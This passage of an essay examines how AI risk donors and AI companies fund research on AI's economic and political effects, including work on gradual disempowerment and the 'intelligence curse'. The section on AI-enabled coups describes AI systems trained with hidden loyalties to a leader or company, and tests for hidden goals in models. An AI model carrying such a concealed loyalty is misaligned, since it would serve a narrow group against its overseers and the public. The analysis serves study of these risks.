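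Economists' high standing made economics an easy choice for AI risk donors, but it does not fully explain that choice, because it should attract every donor equally. The foundations behind the Humanity AI fund saw the same news coverage and gave money to the AI Now Institute and DAIR instead.

### What the other fields offered

The supply explanation is the hardest to test because donors don't publish rejected applications by discipline. The most relevant evidence comes from researchers who already work on AI's harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17 about "human research", which includes interviews, fieldwork, surveys and experiments with people. The survey respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 who study technology and society together, 25 in governance and 10 in ethical theory.

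In every group analyzed, researchers valued human research more than they practiced it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Doubts about whether such research was useful or robust scored only 1.2. One interviewee had to abandon a fully planned study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. The study would have cost $300,000, less than Open Philanthropy gave the forecasting company FutureSearch in 2025. Another interviewee estimated that a computational paper cost under $1,000.

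These answers suggest that more money would produce more research, although most academics will say they lack time and funding. Technical researchers reported about the same shortage of funds as the others, so the survey doesn't show that donors treated social scientists worse. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to research on technology and society.

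Bo and colleagues also found some support for the donors' choices. They described four risks from AI, including human extinction, and asked how useful various methods would be for studying each. For a serious present-day risk, researchers on technology and society, the group most committed to human methods, rated those methods 0.74 points above technical ones. For a serious risk further in the future, the kind donors worry about most, the advantage fell by 0.33 points, to 0.41. Among technical researchers, it was another 0.32 points lower, which left almost no difference (0.09 points).

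Fourcade and colleagues suggest a reason that applies to sociology more widely. Economists tend to look forward from the present, while sociologists tend to explain the present as the result of the past. A donor who wants to know about the 2030s will find the economists' habit more convenient. Ahmed reports a related complaint from campaigners deeply skeptical of AI safety, who felt that its supporters had "a monopoly on the future" while the critics had been too busy with present harms to describe a future anyone would want.

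### Rejecting the premise, or the donors

Some scholars in the neglected fields reject the donors' starting point, but it is unclear how common this is. In Bo and colleagues' survey, participants from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious the four risks, including extinction, were. But most participants came from a conference on safe and ethical AI, where people who think the whole subject is a distraction are probably rare. Ahmed, despite her criticism, said she did not want to discard everything the AI safety community was working on.

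Many economists were just as doubtful and still received money or attention, so disbelief can't be the whole explanation either. Open Philanthropy published skeptical reviews of Davidson's report and helped pay for the survey in which economists forecast nothing close to explosive growth.

An economist who expects bottlenecks disagrees with a donor about a parameter. Sociologists and political economists often have other doubts, and some object to the donors themselves. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, editors of a special journal issue on AI and power, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. A scholar who believes this may not want money from a founding engineer of Skype or a co-founder of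 Facebook, and a grantmaker may be reluctant to offer it.

Many other social scientists have no objection to the donors but have never thought about transformative AI. Most economists were in the same position in 2016, and donors paid for courses and workshops to change that. There is little sign that they made a comparable effort with sociologists. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers find most projects themselves, so a field may produce few applications only because no grantmaker approached its researchers.

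### How much each explains

Donors probably wanted estimates of AI's arrival and effects because they had to decide whether to spend money on AI and how quickly, and they put real effort into checking their assumptions. This practical use explains much less about the size and direction of the later forecasting grants, for which the public record contains one good example of such use and several confidential ones.

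Donors' similarity to the people they funded better explains who received the money, although the evidence is mostly circumstantial. That similarity also affects what donors find useful. A grantmaker with a degree in statistics can quickly put a new estimate of AI's arrival date into a spreadsheet. A study of how often companies overrule their safety testers could change the grant just as much, as it did for the donor choosing between the testing team and bed nets. But the grantmaker has to know that such studies are possible and think to ask for one.

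Supply was a real obstacle to research on the distant future, but less of one to research on how AI companies and governments behave now. Coefficient Giving could make this easier to judge by publishing how many proposals it rejects in each field. Its spending on forecasts in 2026 and 2027 will also be informative. The essay's author expected the figure to be at least $5 million but would like it to be zero. If the AI fund's staff keep spending close to the 2025 amount on forecasts when they could fund safety research instead, they probably find the forecasts useful.

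## Donor-funded research on AI and political power

AI risk donors have taken more interest in political power since 2023, though the sums they have disclosed are small compared with their spending on compute data and forecasts. The main arguments come from three works published in early 2025. All three start from an old idea in political science, that the powerful treat people better when they need their cooperation, and examine what happens once AI can replace that cooperation.

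### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of AI alignment to economies, states and cultures, which are aligned to the extent that they give people what they want. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems can't run without people. For example, a café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending equals about 70% of American output, and workers receive about 60% of output as pay.

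If AI did the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Governments would need fewer taxpayers, and fewer soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Ideologies have also needed living followers, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear with the communities that held them. AI systems that write and spread ideas would weaken that limit.

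All of this could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps people in charge of its army may fear falling behind one that doesn't.

The loss could be hard to notice. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that goes to people falls from 60% to 12%. People's total income doubles, so a donor who watched growth and incomes would see a success, even though the share of the economy's spending that people control has fallen by four-fifths.

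Kulveit and colleagues expect some obvious remedies to backfire. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would make up for lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

The evidence comes mostly from history and political science. Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and soldiers, and Margaret Levi showed how much tax collection depends on people's willingness to comply. Oil states are the main example of states that need their citizens less and are less responsive to them.

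Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support their view of mass schooling as a response to states' dependence on their citizens. But Paglayan argues in *Education or indoctrination?* that governments expanded primary schools after civil wars largely to teach obedience, which is less reassuring about the past than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. States that need people may invest in controlling them, so need alone can't explain why some governments serve their citizens well.

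Jedlička points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and also thinks they leave out organized opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* was published earlier but partly answers the second objection. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This delayed regulation for a long time, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. For disempowerment to be permanent, AI would have to take away the leverage that voters still had over tobacco companies. Kulveit and colleagues don't know at what point that would happen and list it as a question for research.

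They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. An ordinary grant could fund some of their proposals, such as tracking what fraction of major decisions companies leave mainly to AI.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's reports on growth and takeoff, has since studied the risk that people will deliberately seize power with AI's help. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is a long interview about a report he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at Forethought, a research organization.

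People who stage a coup usually need help from soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. A thousand copies of an AI model do not provide the same protection as a thousand people, because whatever makes one copy obey will probably make the others obey too.

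Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that one person. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking until they were strong enough to take over. To reduce these risks, companies should test models for hidden loyalties and share access to their best systems with several groups, and governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier.

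According to a forum post announcing the report *AI-enabled coups*, the danger of such coups is comparable in importance to AI itself taking over, but much more neglected. The post suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. It also says that AI-enabled coups and AI takeover work in similar ways. This similarity probably helped make the subject acceptable to AI risk donors, since a test that finds a hidden goal in a model is useful whether a person put the goal there or it arose by accident in training.

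No one has staged such a coup, so the argument rests on ordinary coups and on guesses about future AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied Ghana closely, found that most soldiers join the side they expect to win, which is why plotters hurry to seize the radio station. A small group can therefore sometimes succeed without AI, so the calculation above exaggerates what AI would add in a country with a history of coups. AI would add more in a stable democracy, where soldiers expect a coup to fail and so don't join.

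Armies might also refuse to give AI so much control, and officers have careers to protect. Kulveit and colleagues' point about military rivalry partly addresses this objection, since a general who would never automate the army in peacetime might do it if an enemy already had.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because they get a return. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company does its engineers' laundry because they could leave for a competitor. If AI could do every job better and more cheaply, neither expense would bring a return. Governments and companies would then resemble rulers who live off oil, except that AI does not run out or need people to pump it.

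Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff with AI from the bottom up, first hiring fewer beginners, whose tasks are the simplest, and later laying off one layer of managers after another. They answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that somebody must still have a reason to pay for the school.

Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground don't free a government from relying on taxpayers, and the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote mentions conflict and authoritarian rule.

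Drago and Laine also propose a warning sign: governments starting to get their revenue the way resource states do. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue, and mining supplies about a third of Congo's. The results are opposite despite the similar shares, as Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world and has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil, and cite a study in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the usual political damage. A donor who wanted an early warning would therefore have to look at institutions as well as revenue.

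The autocracies of Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better test. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to nine, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, found that rulers of oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt.

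A theory based on what people can earn for the state has trouble explaining this, because Omanis got hospitals without becoming much more necessary to the treasury. Drago and Laine answer that rulers who buy off their people still have no economic reason to invest in them, that these rulers could return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones might let them detect and defeat any revolt. The first answer is true but matters little to someone who needs a hospital. The second fits poorly with four decades of progress in Oman. The third is much stronger, and it gives donors the aim of protecting people's ability to organize and resist, which is more specific than keeping everyone employed.

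Drago and Laine want to build defenses against AI catastrophes, spread AI that helps individuals, and strengthen democratic institutions. They hope the defenses will reduce the pressure to centralize control of AI. *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute interview, lists the tension between centralized AI safety and democratization among its topics. Donors face the same tension in their grants. If one government project controlled all the most capable AI, it could more easily keep the technology from terrorists, but its leaders would also have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

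### Who paid for the arguments

This work is hard to credit to particular donors. Kulveit and colleagues thank people for conversations and comments but name no funder, and Drago and Laine don't name one either. Forethought employs Davidson, so it paid for at least part of the coups report, but we can't tell from his salary which donor the money came from. Anyone who adds up grants by title will miss that report, as they would Open Philanthropy's in-house growth reports.

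The writers had close ties to the donors. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, one of whom, Deger Turan, listed an affiliation with Metaculus, one of Open Philanthropy's main forecasting grantees. Davidson sits on the board of Epoch and used to work at Open Philanthropy. According to MATS's page on him, Luke Drago led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, before co-founding a company to build AI models aligned with individual users. That company has since joined the AI developer Thinking Machines. Donors may therefore have supported some of these people without paying for the works.

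### Grants on concentrated power

The Future of Life Institute made the clearest commitment. Its *New $4 million grants program!* announced funding for projects to reduce the concentration of power through AI. The institute's *Fellowship winners 2022* page, which also lists its other programs, reports 13 grants for this one. If the institute spent the full $4 million, the average grant was about $308,000. The $4 million is less than a fifth of Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch.

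The projects use very different methods, from building software for a political purpose to ordinary political science research. Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a grant to OpenMined for a prototype that would let data owners control the use of their data and charge for each query. Another grant funds a review of laws and programs on AI-enabled mass surveillance. The researchers plan to interview experts, draw on studies of terrorism and emergency powers, and identify weaknesses in government that someone could exploit.

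Outside that program, the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes support for "Unmasking AI", an initiative to examine the relationship between large technology companies and governments. It aims to raise public awareness and influence policy, so it is at least as much a campaign as a research project.

The main focus of EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund includes "post-AGI governance", or how to run societies after AI can do most human work. The fund started with about $1 million for all its subjects. It accepts applications from anyone, partly to find projects that nobody at the fund would have thought to request, which should help researchers from unfamiliar fields. Its managers promised the first of its quarterly reports before the end of 2026 and plan to break down grants by cause in them.

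Coefficient Giving can offer far more. In its call for AI governance proposals, which closed on 25 January 2026, it said that it usually starts new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year. It did not publish a total for the call or say how much went to research on power. The call was broader than its list of subject areas suggests. Projects that might qualify included historical case studies of how people managed dangerous technologies and comparisons with "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers, which do hazardous work with few accidents. Sociologists and political scientists have studied such organizations for decades.

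Coefficient Giving expected its governance spending to keep growing in 2026, but it shifted staff time from the open call to finding important gaps itself. This closes one route to funding for sociologists its staff have never heard of.

### What other foundations fund

The foundations behind Humanity AI have made a much larger public commitment. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative, averaging $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving expected to commit about ten times that annual average to AI safety in 2026, but Humanity AI's money is for subjects much closer to the neglected disciplines. eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* lists democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security among them.

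Some of the $500 million is spent outside the joint fund, because the foundations can also make their own grants in line with its aims. The joint fund has been slower to spend. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million for the first grantees in May. Even with the planned open call, the total is less than 4% of the five-year commitment.

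Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first recipients. DAIR got $500,000 to connect researchers who work with communities and to build "grassroots knowledge and power". The Center for Democracy and Technology got the same amount for advocacy on civil rights and civil liberties. These grantees mostly focus on people AI already affects, such as workers and people under surveillance. Much of their work would not have qualified for Coefficient Giving's governance call, which was limited to work likely to have major relevance to a global catastrophe.

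The two groups of donors overlap. Humanity AI also gave $500,000 to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank that could fit among Coefficient Giving's grantees. Civil liberties lawyers and people who worry about coups both want limits on surveillance. But Humanity AI's first grants seem to contain little on what happens to democracy if governments no longer need their citizens' labor, or on whether a company could hide a loyalty in military software, so an AI risk donor shouldn't assume that Humanity AI has covered political power.

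### The subject and the disciplines

AI risk donors have begun to fund research on the neglected subject of AI and political power, but it is much less clear that they have begun to fund the neglected disciplines of political science, sociology and history. The three works have 11 authors, at least one of whom, Drago, studied history and politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, none of whom lists a department in any of those disciplines, and two of them, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, are machine learning researchers.

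Kulveit and colleagues draw on work outside their own fields. They use Tilly and Levi to explain why states serve their citizens, and say that the problem will probably need political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists. But of the seven publications they review under the heading "Economics, History, and Sociology", three are by Robin Hanson and one is by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, so more than half are by economists whom AI risk donors had funded, or their co-authors. Drago and Laine also look outside their fields and quote political scientists at length, but their own explanation is about returns on investment, and they treat Eibl and Hertog's finding about revolt as an exception.

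Outsiders can do good political economy, and these works gave donors specific things to pay for, such as tests for hidden loyalties. But a specialist would probably have questioned what Kulveit and colleagues drew from Paglayan's work, or asked why Drago and Laine's warning sign gives similar results for Norway and Congo. Open Philanthropy commissioned critical reviews of Davidson's growth report from economists. Donors could do the same here with scholars of coups, taxation and oil states, for much less than the cost of a new research program.

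## Economic research paid for by AI companies

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI promised $450 million for research and other work on AI's economic effects. AI risk donors had put roughly $114 million into Epoch AI, Neil Thompson's group at MIT, forecasting and university economists over about ten years. The smallest grant from Anthropic's new fund will be $1 million, nearly as much as the donors' six grants to university economists combined.

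### Promises and payments

Most of the $450 million has been promised but not yet given out. Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, the web page for its $200 million fund, listed priorities but no awards in November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which promised the other $250 million, expected to announce its first economic projects before the end of the year. The foundation can give money away quickly. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports $50 million for 163 nonprofits in October, but those grants were for community services, the arts and local journalism.

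The companies' smaller programs have already chosen researchers. OpenAI picked 14 projects for its Economic Research Exchange, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute has 23 fellows in its third group. Google's *AI and economy researchers* names eight scholars who each get $100,000, computing resources and early access to new models.

| Program | Total | Size of each grant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
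| Anthropic research awards (2025) | Not published | $10,000 to $50,000 | Closed to applications |
| Anthropic Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Mostly $5 million to $30 million | No awards listed |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Not published | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month | 14 projects chosen |
| OpenAI Foundation economic program | $250 million at first | Not published | First projects promised for 2026 |
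| Google AI and economy researchers | $800,000 | $100,000 | Eight scholars chosen |
| Microsoft AI Economy Institute | Not published | Not published | 23 fellows in the third group |

A project on the Exchange lasts up to a year and so costs OpenAI at most $115,000, or $1.6 million for all 14. With Google's grants, that makes $2.4 million. Schmidt Sciences (2026), a philanthropy outside the AI companies, awarded over $3 million to 19 field studies of AI and jobs in a single round. The companies and the foundation have therefore promised far more than the AI risk donors, but the outside grants that anyone can trace are far smaller. (They also pay economists on their own staff, and those salaries are not public.)

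### Anthropic's move toward labor economics

Anthropic began with the Economic Index, a series of reports and public datasets on what people use its Claude models for. In June 2025 it added a grant program, which Anthropic (2025) described as an extension of the index. It encouraged "economists with strong quantitative research backgrounds" to apply. The awards came with $5,000 of credit for using Claude, and recipients had six months to share their findings. That is enough time for someone who already has a dataset and a method, but an anthropologist might need all of it to gain access to one workplace.

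Anthropic said it wanted to support economists of varied political views and to be "politically agnostic", according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. Supporting economists with different politics does not add variety of discipline. Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* calls the ten members of the company's Economic Advisory Council "economic thinkers". They came from universities such as Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics, and advised Anthropic on its research into jobs and growth.

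Anthropic announced the $200 million fund in June 2026 with few details, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on policies to address job losses. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei proposed better tracking of displaced workers, incentives to slow the losses and, if demand for labor fell permanently, measures such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it.

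Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) followed in July with five priorities:

- how companies introduce AI, and whether workers have a say
- retraining and other help for people who have to change jobs
- income support for people who lose work to AI for a long time
- ways to give workers a share in AI's profits before disruption arrives
- public investment, including jobs in teaching, libraries and parks

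The fund would pay for between seven and 40 projects at the usual grant size. Anthropic stopped making small grants because it expected more from ambitious projects and had found many small projects hard to manage. The policies it wants to test are also expensive. Paying 300 people $20,000 a year for five years costs $30 million, not including researchers' pay.

Most of this is labor economics. Applicants might randomly assign teams different ways of introducing AI, some designed with workers' help. They might run a "fire drill", in which a state suddenly expands a promising retraining program to see whether it still works at scale. Anthropic also invites pilots of guaranteed jobs inspired by the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put unemployed young Americans to work on public land in the 1930s. A good trial would provide direct evidence on job guarantees, which Karger and colleagues found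 that the public and economists view differently.

Some of the proposed trials could also test a political concern that comes from oil states, that people who receive a windfall watch their officials less closely. Researchers on the long-term income pilots would measure civic participation as well as work and spending, and another pilot might pay local residents a dividend from AI infrastructure.

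None of the five priorities covers catastrophic risk or how AI companies make decisions, although Anthropic says it will consider ambitious proposals on other subjects. The minimum also rules out most interviews and fieldwork, and even the $300,000 study that one person interviewed by Bo and colleagues had to abandon would have been too small.

### What OpenAI, its foundation and Microsoft invite

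OpenAI launched its Exchange in June 2026 and asked for researchers skilled in causal inference, labor economics, public finance, development and related fields (OpenAI, 2026). Its request for proposals listed ten sets of questions, including one on market structure that mentions concentration and bargaining power. But every proposal had to explain how data on the use of OpenAI's tools would help answer the question. Such data might show whether small companies use AI as intensively as large ones, but would be of little help in finding out which companies persuaded a legislature to change a law.

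The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate, but Reuters describes it as the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so it is hardly an outside funder. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, divides the foundation's $250 million program into better measurement and forecasting, help for workers and communities, and long-term economic security, which includes ways of organizing "post-AI political economies". The foundation is interested in taxes that rise automatically if workers' share of income falls, public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska, and simulations in which AI agents play the people and companies in an economy.

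The OpenAI Foundation's program is closer than Anthropic's to what AI risk donors have funded. The foundation is setting up an Econ Lab to work out what transformative AI means for economics. *Head of Econ Lab*, its job advertisement, suggests that the head might hire an applied economist, a growth or theory economist and "a leader in gradual disempowerment". It does not mention a political scientist or a sociologist. The phrase "gradual disempowerment" became common only after Kulveit and colleagues' paper in early 2025, so the idea reached a company's foundation within about 18 months. The advertisement asks for someone who can talk to both "an AGI-pilled audience and a traditional economist" (AGI is AI about as capable as people across most work). The advertised salary goes up to $600,000 a year.

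Microsoft is more interested in how organizations adopt AI. Its AI Economy Institute first studied education and early careers. The third group of fellows will study "frontier firms", the companies furthest ahead in using AI, according to *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*. Results from such companies could easily overstate what an average employer would gain. But the projects listed in *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* are more varied than the theme suggests. Edoardo Maria Acabbi is modeling how shortages of compute and energy limit adoption, one of the bottlenecks that growth theorists argue about. Serena Booth is studying workers' influence over AI in the workplace, and Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle are examining whether customers get locked in to one AI supplier.

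### Control of questions and results

A company that pays for research can influence it without asking anyone to change the results. It can decide which questions researchers may use its data to study and which findings to publish.

Digital platforms are the closest precedent. Keynes (2026), a Financial Times column available in Arabic translation as *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟*, cites a study which found that European papers using platform data focused disproportionately on effects on consumers, compared with subjects such as workers' rights. The same pattern may appear in research on AI, because a few companies again hold data that nobody else has. But the pattern does not prove that the platforms steered the researchers, since their records may have contained more about customers than about drivers or couriers.

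*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports a harsher comparison from Brad Carson, a former university president, who says Exxon would not let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change. Carson also says he has seen policy papers by former academics whose new employers in the technology industry refused to let them publish, but he would not name the companies. He chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer either.

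The comparison with oil companies is imperfect because an AI company can gain from bad news about jobs. Evidence that AI replaces workers may frighten voters and bring new taxes, but it also shows employers and investors that the product works. Mechanize used the replacement of workers as a selling point. Anthropic's chief executive has for years warned of large job losses, and critics in the Trump administration called this fear-mongering to win favorable regulation. One therefore can't assume that AI companies' research always understates job losses, as one might assume that an oil company's research understates climate change.

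OpenAI's terms for the Exchange leave room for both independence and control. Researchers keep their independence in "study design and analysis", and they or their assistants must do the analysis themselves. They sign a confidentiality agreement to get the data, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists, and coordinate publication through the company's review. OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal when a company shares sensitive data, but almost any unwelcome result could need more context. The published terms do not give OpenAI a veto, and they do not say that a researcher may publish over its objection. A project also has to produce only one written output, which can be a memo. (The final contracts may be clearer, since OpenAI called these terms preliminary.)

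Selective publication can mislead even if every study is honest. Suppose ten teams examine companies that adopted AI. Five find that employment fell by 6% and five find that it rose by 2%, for an average fall of 2%. If the AI company that supplied the data holds back three of the studies that found a fall, the other seven show an average fall of only 0.3%, and a senator who read them all would think that employment had barely changed.

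One researcher told Keynes that grants from funders such as OpenAI are too small to make leading academics alter or hide their results, and economists also have reputations to protect. This is convincing for a $25,000 grant but less so for a $30 million one, which could support a research center for years and make its director think about getting the next grant. Concern for reputation also deters economists from altering results more than from withholding them, because outsiders don't see unpublished papers.

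Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economists, offers a partial remedy. Earlier in 2026 his team published the method it would use to measure disruption in the labor market, and he argues that fixing the method in advance prevents the company from hiding bad results. This commitment helps most if the company also promises dates for its updates, because outsiders would then notice a missing one. It can't help with questions the team never chose to study. Google's money has fewer conditions, since its eight scholars can spend it as they choose.

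### The departures from OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, who later helped organize "We Must Act Now", left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm." eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes the original WIRED report. WIRED's sources said that at least one other economist had left and that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on job losses.

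OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the outcomes, and that his view was "not that we shouldn't talk about" hard subjects. Taking responsibility could mean publishing bad news together with a remedy or withholding it until there is one.

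OpenAI's structure makes the complaint plausible. Economic research once belonged to a team that studied whether the world was ready for advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded that team when its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and the economists moved under Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, a political strategist known for damage control. Brundage had also complained about limits on publishing, which he attributed partly to OpenAI's high profile, since it meant that many people reviewed everything the company released.

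OpenAI has since published research on job losses. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an April study by the company that sorted occupations by risk. The study found that AI could in theory do 90% of the tasks in the most exposed occupations, but that unemployment had risen less in them than in those facing the least immediate change. OpenAI therefore does not ban research on job losses, but this study was reassuring, and its publication doesn't show what happened to other studies. Public reports establish that at least one economist found the limits serious enough to leave, but they don't identify a particular finding that OpenAI suppressed.

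### Economists on leave

When Anton Korinek joined Anthropic's advisory council, he took no pay, to keep his independence. By July 2026 he was on leave from the University of Virginia and, as Buie-Moltz reports, head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic. He had been writing about AI and unemployment for years, so nothing suggests that his opinions came from the job. But he can no longer defend his independence by saying that Anthropic doesn't pay him.

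Anthropic also hired Charles Jones of Stanford, and Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago. Both are on leave from their universities. Jones, a growth theorist, calculated how much society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If he returns to that question, his employer could have to pay for part of the spending he recommends. Anthropic promises its grants mainly to labor economics, while recruiting growth theorists for its own staff.

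Because these economists are on leave, they have jobs to return to and a reason to guard their reputations, which gives them some protection that people who only hope to be hired don't have. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard, told Tiku that most people on his floor at MIT had imagined working for Anthropic one day, and that such hopes can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI and work, expects the new recruits to push for more public data. But she fears losing them as public voices, because few experts are trusted by both the public and their peers.

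Some economists have turned the companies down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026), Bharat Chandar, who worked with Brynjolfsson on the study of young workers, and the lawyer Kevin Frazier describe colleagues leaving universities for a "Silicon Tower." They worry that knowledge about AI is becoming concentrated inside the companies, where staff use models months ahead of the public ones.

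The pool of independent researchers is already small. Of Google's eight scholars, Daniel Björkegren also has a project on OpenAI's Exchange, Avinash Collis works part-time for OpenAI as an economist in residence, and Brian Jabarian is a Microsoft fellow. Researchers supported by several companies may depend less on any one of them, but no less on the industry.

Funding from AI risk donors doesn't guarantee independence from AI companies either. Bak-Coleman (2026), who criticizes the whole network, points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that Page Hedley, a co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, has also been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Epoch AI's work for Google DeepMind and Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic are similar ties. But unlike AI companies, the donors don't control the data their grantees need, so a grantee who annoys Coefficient Giving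 can still publish.

### What only the companies can supply

Only an AI company can see what millions of people ask its models to do. An accountant answering a survey may not remember how often she uses AI, and she can't say whether other accountants have moved from asking questions to handing over whole tasks. In an analysis of jobs data, Brookings called Anthropic's records the best source on workers' use of generative AI. Anthropic publishes much of this data, so economists can use it to criticize the company without asking permission. Researchers on OpenAI's Exchange see more detail, but under a confidentiality agreement.

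Brookings also found that Claude's users do a great deal of coding, partly because Claude is known for it, so one company's records can give a distorted picture of the economy. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, describes a more basic limit. A worker's conversations with ChatGPT can't show whether her employer is about to replace her with an AI agent, because the employer makes that decision and she may use the chatbot as usual until the day she loses her job.

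Employment records have been more useful than usage data as evidence on job losses. University researchers used payroll records to produce the study of young American workers, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes as some of the earliest large-scale evidence that AI was affecting entry-level jobs. Anders Humlum, whose Danish study linked workers' jobs to their employers' use of AI, now has a project on OpenAI's Exchange.

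Governments could routinely compare how companies use AI with what happens to their staff. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Economics Institute under Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize with Acemoglu. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that more than 30 companies, including BT and Rolls-Royce, agreed to give the institute data on AI in their workplaces, and that the institute planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If the developers share their records too, civil servants could make the comparison themselves, and the developers would not decide whether to publish it.
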